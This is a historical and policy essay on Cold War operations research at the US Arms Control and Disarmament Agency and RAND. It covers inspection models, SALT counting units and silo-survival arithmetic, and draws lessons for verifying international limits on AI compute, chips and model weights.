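# Cold War Operations Research in Arms Control Agencies and Its Uses for Verifying AI Agreements

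## Who did the analysis, and what there is to verify

Operations research uses mathematics, statistics and models to advise decision-makers. British commanders came to rely on it in the Second World War to learn how to use new weapons such as radar and airborne depth charges. The Americans soon took it up, and in the Cold War analysts applied it to agreements with the Soviet Union, studying which weapons a treaty should limit, how inspectors could check it, and how much cheating would matter. From 1961 much of this work ran through the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small agency with a legal duty to do research. Similar questions now arise about artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers and officials want international rules on the most powerful systems, and rival states will want to know whether the others follow them.

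### From depth charges to disarmament

The physicist P.M.S. Blackett joined Britain's Coastal Command in the spring of 1941, when its aircraft were having little success against German submarines. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes his work there. Crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, because a submarine that spotted the aircraft had about two minutes to dive and could reach that depth in that time. Blackett and his colleagues found from the combat records that this was true on average but useless for choosing a depth, because a submarine that had two minutes to dive was out of sight and the pilot no longer knew where to aim. The submarines he could hit were those that had spotted the aircraft late and had dived only about 25 feet.

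A made-up example shows why the average misled people. Suppose 60 of every 100 submarines get the full two minutes and 40 do not. Suppose also that a charge at the right depth sinks 1 in 100 of the hidden boats and 1 in 10 of those the pilot can still locate. The deep setting then sinks 0.6 boats per hundred attacks, and the shallow setting sinks 4. Coastal Command changed the setting to 25 feet, and captured German crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

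The US Army Air Forces wanted to keep such analysts after the war. General Henry "Hap" Arnold put $10 million of leftover research money into a group at the Douglas Aircraft Company, and in 1948 the group became the RAND Corporation, an independent non-profit. Wartime analysts had mostly taken the weapons as given and asked how to use them. RAND's staff also asked which weapons the Air Force should have, and compared whole forces by their costs and effects under stated assumptions, an approach called systems analysis. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961, brought some systems analysts into the Pentagon.

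One study from those years mattered a good deal for arms control. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Air Force officer Glenn Kent describes spending most of a year comparing missiles, missile defences and fallout shelters. He concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American defence by building a larger attack for less money. If that is right, neither side can make itself safe by spending more, and a limit on both sides starts to look attractive.

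By then the methods had reached disarmament talks. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva twice, once on detecting nuclear tests and once on preventing surprise attack. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, author of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, advised the American delegation at the surprise-attack talks. For the same talks, McRae, Lowry and Harrison built a mathematical model to judge inspection schemes, described in *Stability* (1958). They assumed that a rational government attacks only if it can do a critical level of damage to the enemy's cities while keeping retaliation against its own below a level it can bear. They then calculated the results of a first strike by either side. In the safest case, the attacker suffers critical damage and fails to inflict it. In the worst case, either side could win by striking first, so each has reason to attack and to fear that the other will.

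McRae and colleagues found little hope that inspection could remove the danger. Fewer than 100 next-generation Soviet missiles, if they got through, could destroy the United States "beyond hope of recovery". Without almost perfect controls or effective missile defences, the best available stability rested on fear of mutual annihilation. Some American staff thought inspection could make things worse, since it would show each side where to aim. The model depended heavily on two damage thresholds that McRae and colleagues simply assumed, and they conceded that the political motives for war were hard to quantify. Still, it gave negotiators a way to ask what an inspection scheme was meant to achieve.

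In a memorandum that President Eisenhower's science adviser sent to the State Department, the President's Science Advisory Committee warned against relying on temporary study groups for each conference (Killian, in *Letter From Killian to Herter*). The committee wanted a standing body with a small staff and contracts to places such as RAND. It wanted this body outside any single department, because a single department would be "necessarily slanted". The committee also noted that full inspection of armed forces might take tens of thousands of people, and suggested random sampling, which factories used for quality control.

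In *The Future of Arms Control*, published in the journal *Operations Research* in 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling treated arms control as an extension of military strategy, in which enemies share an interest in avoiding war, limiting it if it comes, and spending less on preparing for it. Good arms control policy would therefore need the same kind of analysis as good military policy.

### An agency with a duty to know

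ACDA had political as well as technical origins. James Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Eisenhower's State Department set up a small disarmament unit in 1960 largely to answer John F. Kennedy's charge that the administration did not take arms control seriously. As president, Kennedy asked Congress for a larger organization.

The U.S. Congress' *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) became law on September 26, 1961, and gave the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency four jobs: research for policy, international negotiations, public information, and running any American part in the control systems that a treaty might create. The agency's director became the principal adviser on arms control and disarmament to both the Secretary of State and the President. The act also required him to study the detection and inspection of every kind of armament,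 from thermonuclear to bacteriological; the monitoring of weapons tests; the analysis of national budgets and factory output for signs of arms spending; the design of international control bodies; the training of their inspectors; and the economic effects of disarmament.

Advisers thought a decision needed nearly this much breadth. In 1961 James Fisk's *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* listed the factors to weigh in judging a nuclear test ban. They included the military stakes for all sides, the technical means of detecting violations, what a country's own intelligence could add, and the costs of running the controls and of evading them. Fisk pointed out that the means of detection and evasion both change, so a judgement could become outdated.

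ACDA usually had 200 to 300 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, too few to do all this itself. Congress had told the director to use existing government and private facilities as far as possible, and he did so by contract. ACDA awarded its first research contract on February 26, 1962, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1963), and defence firms soon held many of its contracts. Sylvania had $354,000 to design inspection for a ban on weapons of mass destruction in space and for limits on missile flight tests. Bendix worked on monitoring the production of missiles and bombers, and political scientists at MIT worked on arms control in developing regions. A RAND study of how arms control would affect strategic nuclear forces was still under negotiation. ACDA planned to spend $11 million on research in the next fiscal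 year, including about $5.9 million on inspection, verification and the response to violations. Field tests made up $2.4 million of that $5.9 million.

RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, both non-profit centres, got most of their income from Pentagon work. The GAO, Congress's auditor, described contracts under which such centres sold the Defense Department professional effort by the man-month. The Air Force also paid for RAND's writing on arms control, such as Averch's *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control* (1963). ACDA was therefore using analysts whose larger customer was the Defense Department.

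The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Verification and Response in Disarmament Agreements* (1963) gives definitions that remain useful. Verification means all the ways in which one nation can determine whether another is complying. Inspection, meaning visits and other activities by people under agreed procedures, is one of those ways. A response is whatever a nation or international body does once it has information that someone is breaking the agreement. These distinctions matter because a country may verify a treaty without inspectors, and may detect a violation without knowing how to respond.

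From 1962, a Research Council of senior officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) reviewed outside projects. According to the agency's history of the Johnson years, contractors collected data and built tools, and the staff used them to form policy. This worked poorly at first. Managing contracts left the agency's military analysts little time for their own research, and contractors often worked on problems the staff had not posed. Much of the data belonged to other departments, and in at least one case ACDA waited more than two years for it. This improved later in the decade, when contractors wrote computer models of nuclear exchanges that the staff could run on proposed limits. In fiscal year 1968 the agency also merged its scattered studies of strategic weapons into two large contracts, one on offence and one on defence. A small share of the money went to basic mathematics,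 including game theory, for which ACDA hired the Princeton firm Mathematica.

The research topics also changed. In its first two years ACDA mostly studied general and complete disarmament, the official American plan for nations to give up their armed forces in stages under international control. By the end of 1963 the partial nuclear test ban, the Washington–Moscow hot line and a UN resolution against weapons of mass destruction in space had convinced the agency that progress would come one measure at a time. It shifted its research toward goals it might reach in ten to twenty years, but did not set up a committee to define them until April 1965, after "many false starts".

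Assumptions about inspection also changed. Early studies examined what inspectors would need if they had to provide all the assurance themselves, with little help from a country's own intelligence. They found that inspectors would need so much access that ACDA doubted any government would accept it. Later studies assumed that intrusion had to be kept low and relied more on what each side could observe for itself.

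### The agreements

The 1963 test ban is an example of a limit shaped by what could be verified. Several kinds of sensor could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Goodby explains that seismographs had trouble telling underground explosions from earthquakes and might miss a small explosion set off in a large cavern. The parties left underground tests out of the ban. Goodby was on ACDA's staff, so he may be biased in giving the agency much of the credit, but ACDA did write the first draft.

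Eight agreements come up repeatedly in the history that follows. In the table, "national means" stands for a state's own satellites, seismographs and other remote sensors.

| Agreement | Date | What it limited | How the parties checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear explosions everywhere except underground | National means only |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to further states | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit declared nuclear material |
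| SALT I | 1972 | Numbers of long-range missile launchers; missile defences | National means, with a ban on interference and deliberate concealment |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974; in force 1990 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Seismographs; from 1990 also measurements at the test site |
| SALT II | 1979; never in force | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower ceilings for missiles with several warheads | National means, agreed data and counting rules |
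| INF Treaty | 1987; ended 2019 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchange, on-site inspection, permanent monitors at missile plants |
| START | 1991; expired 2009 | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | Data exchange, many kinds of inspection, shared missile-test signals |
| New START | 2010; term ended February 2026 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Data exchange, notifications, up to 18 inspections a year |

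For about fifteen years after SALT I, the superpowers checked each other's compliance with missile limits from a distance. Soviet and American inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites only under the INF Treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors visited civilian nuclear plants from the start, mostly in countries without nuclear weapons.

### What an AI agreement could limit

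A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Developers produce the weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the numbers. Compute is the processing power this takes, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Deployment means running the finished model for users, which also takes chips.

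An agreement could set its limit at any of these points. States might cap the number of chips, register their locations, limit the size of training runs, or ask for notice before a run begins. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computers would confirm this before granting access. For deployment, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test how far a model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Rules on weights would say who may hold them and how they must guard them. These rules look hardest to police, since a file can be copied and stored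 without a factory or silo.

Most proposals start from compute for this reason. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that advanced models require it, that large clusters of chips are easy to detect, and that chips, unlike ideas, can be withheld by their suppliers. TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. But a data centre is harder to verify than a missile in a silo, which has only one purpose. The data centre may be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and a satellite photograph will not show which. Inspecting the model would not help much either, because current interpretability methods are too weak to prove its properties to an outsider.

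Baker and colleagues therefore divide the checking into four jobs. For declared computing, the verifier must confirm that the models and outputs were produced as the party claims, and that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, the verifier must make sure that known data centres are not doing extra work, and that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large scattered stock of chips. The four jobs cover only large operations, which use thousands of chips over several months.

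They propose six layers of evidence for these jobs:

- security features inside the chips, which log what the chips do
- devices that tap the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use from outside
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. ACDA's experience with self-sufficient inspection is a reason to be wary of such a strong claim. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the present. The technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until engineers solve a long list of problems, and nobody has clear evidence of how well the human layers would work against a determined state.

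The AI proposals have an advantage over the inspections that worried ACDA because software can do some of the inspecting. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, lets one party run agreed code on another party's private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have already demonstrated a version of this. He thinks it is good enough for ordinary commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China. For rival powers, he suggests that a developer record sealed digital fingerprints of its computations as it makes them. The two sides could later check the work against the fingerprints in a neutral data centre that they guard jointly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed widely on whether verification built into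 hardware could work between states. Optimists spoke of two years and tens of millions of dollars and pessimists called it totally impossible, a gap that mostly reflects how little has been tried.

So far, governments have signed only AI agreements that don't require them to verify each other's compliance. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised the risks of advanced AI and promised to cooperate. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but under it each government supervises its own side. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but arranged no way to check. The EU, the United States and China have audits or reporting duties for developers at home, which are a form of verification, but not between states. When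 Harack wrote in April 2026, a US–China treaty on AI oversight was still hypothetical, though the two countries could verify one if they ever agreed to it. His account would not cover any talks that opened later that year.

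## Choosing what to limit and how to count it

Before anyone can verify an agreement, its negotiators have to choose something to count. Governments worry about the damage a nuclear attack would do, or the harm a powerful AI model might cause, but inspectors can't count harm that hasn't happened. Negotiators therefore choose a stand-in that the other side can see and that will keep roughly the same relation to the danger for as long as the agreement lasts. Few things meet both conditions. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but the silo may be empty, and the warheads that would do the damage are small enough to hide in a shed.

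Nuclear material is close to ideal for limiting and counting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that IAEA inspectors track uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both are fairly rare and emit radiation. Physics also sets, within limits, how much of either a bomb needs, so a limit in kilograms means much the same from one decade to the next. Negotiators had no unit this convenient for missiles.

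### What satellites and inspectors could check

In 1962 the Inspection Study Group, an interagency panel in Washington, judged that American intelligence could probably check Soviet declarations of strategic aircraft, fixed missile launch sites, airfields, ports, major warships, and missile submarines with their launch tubes. It was much less confident about the missiles themselves. A factory can store finished missiles indoors, and a crew can drive a mobile launcher away, but a silo takes a lot of digging and can't be moved. The panel therefore suggested that any agreement on missile numbers should also cover fixed launch sites.

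The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), an interagency study for the coming talks with Moscow, supports this. It estimated that the Soviets had between 904 and 914 hardened launchers for land-based missiles, a spread of about one per cent, and between 6,750 and 10,215 surface-to-air missile launchers.

The panel also looked for ways to inspect less. Every weapon depends on parts, production stages or specialists that are essential to making or fielding it, and inspectors who concentrate on these "critical components" learn the most per visit. The panel liked this as a working method but warned against writing it into a treaty. If the text let inspectors look only at critical components, a party could always find a technical way around them. For example, if a treaty opened only the plants that make one kind of guidance unit, a state could guide its missiles with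 another kind, and inspectors would have no right to visit the plant that made it. The panel therefore wanted inspectors to have broad rights of access that they could choose to use narrowly.

The panel also worried about names, because the Soviet Union had got around earlier declarations to international bodies by giving its equipment special designations that nobody could match to the usual ones. The panel asked for every designation in use, exact coordinates, and specifications that both sides understood. It also called for field trials, since nobody yet knew how little inspection would be enough.

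In its early studies, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency assumed what it called "self-sufficient" inspection. It considered this the conservative choice, even where inspectors would gather information that American intelligence already had.

The Study Group's work helps explain why that premise led to such intrusive demands. To check a limit inside one zone of a country, inspectors also had to make sure nobody was moving weapons out of the zone, and watching the traffic took more people than any other task. The panel considered guarding every zone boundary in the country but rejected the idea as impractical. Given the Soviet record, ACDA had little hope of winning so much access. A declassified history from the NRO, the agency that runs America's spy satellites, describes a stalemate that lasted from 1946 to 1970. The United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and Soviet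 negotiators usually replied that they would accept none before general and complete disarmament.

The conservative assumption was therefore less safe than it looked, because an inspection plan provides no assurance if nobody signs it. After ACDA turned to what a country could check by itself, its contractors studied unmanned sensors, ways to make them tamper-proof, and whether the United States could verify limits on a missile's characteristics by watching its test launches and re-entries. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, said that an agreement on strategic weapons might have to depend on such unilateral means. Around the same time, American diplomats told Moscow that they would place "maximum reliance on national means of verification" and that the limits should apply to launchers, not missiles, to simplify checking.

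### Launchers and warheads

Limiting launchers had another practical advantage. As the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out about a later proposal, if two countries cut their missiles but leave the silos standing, either can secretly put missiles back into them.

In 1969 the launcher was also a fair measure of a land-based force. The United States had 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and 1,065 warheads to go on them. Across all strategic forces, though, the choice of unit already decided who seemed to be ahead. These are the officials' figures for the end of June 1969:

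| Unit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,046–1,056 |
| Warheads on all missiles and heavy bombers | 4,206 | 1,505 |
| Total explosive power, in megatons | 5,826 | 7,372 |
| Explosive power adjusted for the area it destroys | 4,528 | 2,835 |

The last row corrects for the fact that a bomb ten times as powerful does not destroy ten times the area.

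The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of SALT I, froze land-based launchers at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. A critic complained in *The SALT Process* that the negotiators had limited "a hole in the ground". The agreement also capped launch tubes on submarines but left out bombers and warheads.

The United States was by then fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by the office of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, projected that the force of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based missile, would go from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new silos. The United States would thus gain about 1,000 warheads without breaking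 any rule, while a country that cheated by hiding 50 extra single-warhead silos would have gained only 50.

MIRVs also changed what a surprise attack could achieve. Suppose two sides have 1,000 silos each, and one warhead has an even chance of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos, which leaves the victim with 500 missiles and the attacker with none. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can fire 667 missiles and send two warheads at each silo. Each silo then has a one in four chance of surviving, so the victim keeps 250 missiles with 750 warheads, while the attacker still has 333 missiles with about 1,000 warheads. On paper, the attacker now gains an advantage by striking first, even though both sides started with the same number of launchers as in the first case.

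Kissinger came to the same conclusion in 1983, in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, where he wrote that multiple warheads had "doomed the SALT approach". He explained that the United States had gone ahead with MIRVs because they were its only funded offensive programme, Washington doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. His office's 1972 notes gave a slightly different account, in which the Americans had tried to limit MIRV testing and deployment, which they thought they could verify, while the Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment but refused the inspections this would need. His office also cited the gap as a point in the agreement's favour, since the agreement slowed Soviet programmes and left American ones alone. The American negotiators saw the loophole in counting launchers and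 expected to use it themselves. An AI agreement could easily go the same way, because each government will prefer units that leave its own strengths out of the count.

According to Friel (2012), the United States had more than 10,000 warheads on a little over 2,000 missiles and bombers by the time of the SALT II talks. The two counts may treat bomber loads differently, but most of the growth was real. *SALT II*, by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, says that the agreements "in fact exacerbated" the arms race by not limiting MIRVs. Some in Washington were alarmed, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a Soviet strike on Minuteman extremely unlikely, and National Security Council staff analysts argued that missile submarines would deter one even if it became technically possible.

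Officials in Washington also couldn't agree on a better unit. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973, wanted to limit throw weight, the load a missile can carry, because large Soviet missiles could eventually deliver many accurate warheads. Kissinger thought it would be easier to negotiate limits on launchers and on missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). At a breakfast in August 1974, he proposed letting the Soviets have more launchers in return for an American lead in missiles with MIRVs. Schlesinger replied that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" if the missiles lacked accuracy and throw weight.

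A limit on launchers encourages governments to put as many warheads as they can on each one. In its 1983 report, which the think tank NIPP (2024) has reprinted in part, President Reagan's Commission on Strategic Forces instead recommended spreading a given number of warheads over more launchers, so that each launcher would be a less tempting target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles* quotes the commission's view that an agreement equating the huge Soviet SS-18 with a small single-warhead missile would be "destabilizing in the extreme". Negotiators had by then begun to change how they counted. SALT II set lower ceilings for missiles with several warheads, and START later used attributed warheads, so both sides could keep counting visible objects while giving them different weights.

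### RAND's attempt to count computing power

Warhead counts still left out quality, much of which depended on computers by the 1970s. Paxson (1975) tried to quantify this at RAND in *Computers and Strategic Advantage*. The practical question was whether Western firms should sell advanced computers to the Soviet Union.

Paxson defined a force's strategic power as its number of weapon units multiplied by the square of its technology level. He squared the technology level because a warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target rises with the inverse square of its miss distance, and he assumed that better technology shrinks this distance in proportion. Computing power seemed to double every six years in the United States and every ten in the Soviet Union, so when he estimated each country's technology level, he assumed that computers sped up American military technology more than Soviet, by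 a ratio of ten to six.

With both countries set at 1 in 1950, this gave an average level of 1.46 for American forces and 1.19 for Soviet ones at the end of 1974. The 1,000 American units were worth 1,000 × 1.46², or about 2,130, and the 1,500 Soviet units were worth 1,500 × 1.19², or about 2,120. By this calculation, better American technology almost exactly made up for smaller numbers.

Paxson next set up a game in which each side chose how much of its force to modernise by 1982, weighing the balance of power against the cost. With the Soviet Union relying on its own computers, the two sides would stay level if the United States modernised about 33 per cent of its force and the Soviet Union 54 per cent. If Soviet weapons could use American technology of 1974, staying level would require the United States to modernise 95 per cent and the Soviet Union 74 per cent, nearly tripling American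 spending.

The weak point is the conversion of computing power into military strength. Paxson had data on computer speed and memory, but he chose the conversion constants because the results seemed "intuitively about right", and he offered no other defence. Because the balance depends on the square of each country's technology level, a 5 per cent error in one country's level shifts it by about 10 per cent. Paxson acknowledged that computers also help with research, production, maintenance and command, that his ratio captured at most their effect on accuracy, and that it could not predict how a nuclear war would go. He still thought something like it would guide officials, which is plausible and a bit worrying.

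### Units for an AI agreement

Limits on AI compute depend on a similar conversion, from arithmetic operations to what a model can do. The evidence for this conversion is better than what Paxson had, and it shows the rate changing fast. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) uses an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

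Suppose that governments set a limit of 10²⁵ operations because models above it look dangerous. At this rate, a developer could reach the same ability with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 3.7 × 10²³ after three, or 1/27 of the limit. After five years, the life of the SALT I freeze, it would need 1/243 of the limit. MIRVs, by comparison, only doubled the number of warheads on the Minuteman force. Scher and Thiergart add that progress could speed up once AI systems do much of the research.

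How much this matters depends on what the agreement is for. Whoever has the most compute can use the better methods too, so large training runs will probably keep producing the strongest models. If governments mainly want to monitor the leading developers, a high threshold may be enough for years. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. Baker suggests updating it for this reason, but each cut brings more companies and buildings under inspection, and governments that accepted the first threshold may resist later cuts.

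Another answer is to freeze the methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict training runs above a monitored threshold to an approved list of techniques, covering areas such as model architectures, training algorithms and data preparation. This would slow the drift at its source. But a verifier can't see a training algorithm from outside and would need access to the code, the kind of intrusion that ACDA's early studies could not get around.

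Most of the other candidates are easier to see. The figures here are Scher and Thiergart's estimates.

| Unit | What an outsider can see | How it drifts from capability |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Almost nothing without records or access to the chips | The same ability takes about a third as many operations each year |
| AI chips | Fewer than 20 factories make them; afterwards they are small and easy to move | Newer chips do more, and better methods make old chips worth more |
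| Data centres | Large buildings, but not what the computers inside are doing | Small sites can work together as one large one |
| Power use | Large sites stand out, small ones do not | Chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year |
| Model weights | Nothing, since they are a file | Very little, until someone trains the model further |

Data centres might replace silos as the thing to count if each giant training run stayed at one site, but distributed training lets separate sites share the work over a network. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state splitting a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A government determined to cheat could afford the split even if it made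 the run 30 per cent more expensive. The power needed will also fall. At 1.6 times more work per watt each year, the same computing needs a quarter of the electricity after three years.

Inspecting every medium-sized data centre would be wasteful, since more than 80 per cent of the power that data centres use goes to work other than AI, and some of them run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards, using a register that inspectors can check against what they find, and monitor data centres as well. Chips look like the best available unit to count because so few factories make them, and a treaty could give each type a fixed weight based on its performance, much as START did for types of missile.

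A treaty would still have to say what an AI chip is. Baker and colleagues distinguish the chip from the accelerator, the circuit board that carries it along with memory, and from the server that holds several boards, so the parties would have to agree which of these to count. The draft treaty defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and leaves the details to an annex. A manufacturer could describe a chip suitable for AI as a graphics processor, which is close to what Soviet officials did with their special designations. American officials have already had to revise the definitions in their export controls.

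*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised accelerators and leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to later research. That scope is reasonable for a study, but the Study Group's warning about critical components would apply to a treaty with the same scope. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice anyone pooling consumer chips on a large scale. In case they are wrong, an agreement could let inspectors concentrate on accelerators but keep their right to ask about other chips.

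The *How to Catch a GPU* survey also distinguishes thresholds on total operations from thresholds on processing speed. A limit on speed is simpler to check, because a verifier can work it out from the number and type of chips. But it only delays a determined developer, who can do the same computation with half the chips in twice the time. A limit on total operations prevents this workaround, but someone has to account for what the chips did over months.

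All these units rest on the assumption that the danger starts with a large training run. Since late 2024, developers have also got better results by letting finished models compute for longer on each question. A threshold on training operations doesn't count this computation, which is called inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical limit that would at least separate training from inference. Inspectors would allow groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and only slow ones to the outside. Such a group can answer text questions efficiently but is of little use in a large distributed training run, and inspectors could check the cabling without reading any code. The limit would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model.

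For such a model, the weights matter most because they track capability most closely, but outsiders can't see them. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights of dangerous models in a few closely watched data centres, which would give inspectors places to visit. This depends on security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a copy, and they warn that building it could take many years. It also wouldn't work for models whose weights are already public, such as those published by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. People can run small models on a laptop, so if one of those turned out to be dangerous, a verifier would have to watch ordinary computers.

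## Working out how large a violation matters

No inspection plan catches everything, so governments that sign an agreement have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. For nuclear missiles, Cold War analysts could calculate an answer. They worked out how many of one side's missiles would survive a surprise attack if both sides kept to the agreement, then repeated the calculation with some hidden weapons added to the attacker's forces. If the two results were close, the hidden weapons didn't matter much. Analysts called this a strategic exchange model, and it can be a few lines of arithmetic or a large computer program.

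### Counting the silos that survive

The simplest version needs the number of silos, the number of warheads the attacker sends at each, and two probabilities. Reliability is the chance that a missile launches and delivers its warhead properly. Kill probability is the chance that a warhead destroys its silo once it arrives.

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has a reliability of 0.8 and a kill probability of 0.7. Each warhead destroys its silo with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so a silo survives one warhead with probability 0.44 and both with probability 0.44², or 0.194. About 194 silos survive. If the kill probability is 0.5, each warhead destroys its silo with probability 0.4, and about 1,000 × 0.6² = 360 silos survive.

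The victim keeps nearly twice as many missiles in the second case, and a small error in one estimate can produce the whole difference. A standard formula gives the kill probability as 1 − 0.5^((r/m)²), where r is the distance within which the warhead destroys the silo and m is the typical miss distance, which half the warheads beat. If r is 300 metres, a typical miss of 300 metres gives a kill probability of 0.5, and a typical miss of 228 metres gives 0.7. An analyst could therefore confuse the two cases by misjudging Soviet accuracy by 72 metres, and American analysts had to infer that accuracy largely from watching Soviet test flights at a distance. Soviet accuracy was also improving. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, the Soviet missiles in development by 1972 combined heavy payloads with better accuracy and several warheads each, and were becoming a real threat to Minuteman.

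Chance adds much less uncertainty than the inputs do. With 1,000 silos, it would rarely move the figure of 194 by more than 25 in either direction. Running the model repeatedly would therefore not reduce the uncertainty from the inputs.

The arithmetic also assumes that the two warheads fail independently. If both are on the same missile, 200 silos survive because the missiles aimed at them fail, and 72 of the other 800 survive both warheads, for a total of 272. An attacker would destroy more silos by aiming warheads from different missiles at each one, but that is harder to plan.

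In this table the attacker has cheated by hiding some extra warheads, and sends each one as a third shot at a silo.

| Hidden warheads | Survivors if kill probability is 0.7 | Survivors if kill probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | 360 |
| 100 | 183 | 346 |
| 500 | 139 | 288 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 216 |

A hundred hidden missiles with one warhead each would be a serious breach of any treaty, but they would destroy only about 11 more silos when the kill probability is 0.7. The attacker could get the same result by cutting its typical miss distance from 228 metres to 223, and SALT I did not limit accuracy.

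The importance of a violation also depends on the size of the forces, and one that hardly matters between two huge arsenals could be decisive after deep cuts. If the victim had only 100 silos and the attacker 200 declared warheads, the same hundred hidden warheads would cut the survivors from 19 to 9.

Larger models added bombers, submarines, missile defences and cities. In *Games and Simulations*, Dalkey (1964) described three linked models that RAND was building. The quickest could play 25,000 pairs of strategies against each other in two minutes. The most detailed one matched individual weapons to targets and accounted for flight times and which tanker aircraft refuelled which bombers. Analysts would use the quick model to find a plan and the detailed one to check whether it still worked under those constraints. Dalkey warned against mistaking a simulation for reality and treated the results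 as hypotheses, because military science was still undeveloped, real battles were too rare to serve as tests, and exercises were usually ambiguous.

Dalkey also showed how much the results depend on what the analyst assumes governments want. In a simple version of the game, each side fires either at the enemy's weapons or at its cities. Firing at cities is never the worse choice, so both sides do it and both are ruined. He then assumed that each additional unit of damage matters more to a government as the total approaches catastrophe. In his symmetrical example, each side now does best by aiming 37.5 per cent of its force at enemy weapons, and neither suffers catastrophic damage. He thought this assumption, too, was probably a vast oversimplification. Exchange models are therefore more reliable for counting surviving silos than for judging what the survivors are worth.

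### The Verification Panel

By the late 1960s, ACDA's staff could run their contractors' exchange models on proposed limits. GAO told Congress in 1983 that the agency had since lost ready use of a large one. In July 1969 the Nixon administration created the Verification Panel to judge whether the United States could monitor Soviet forces under an agreement. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the panel became the main forum for every technical question in SALT and met nearly fifty times by October 1972. Kissinger chaired it, and ACDA was one of several agencies represented. The attendance list in *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970) includes two ACDA officials, the Attorney General, and people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA.

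The White House's *Verification Panel Meeting, October 31, 1969* (1969), William Hyland's minutes of an early session, shows how officials used the models and how far they trusted them. The panel was comparing possible American proposals, partly by a computer's calculation of how many Americans and Soviets would die in a war. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said the calculation did not match the actual American war plan. He knew that many people thought the computer underestimated deaths, but he wasn't sure that the calculation covered all the factors, and he promised to study it further.

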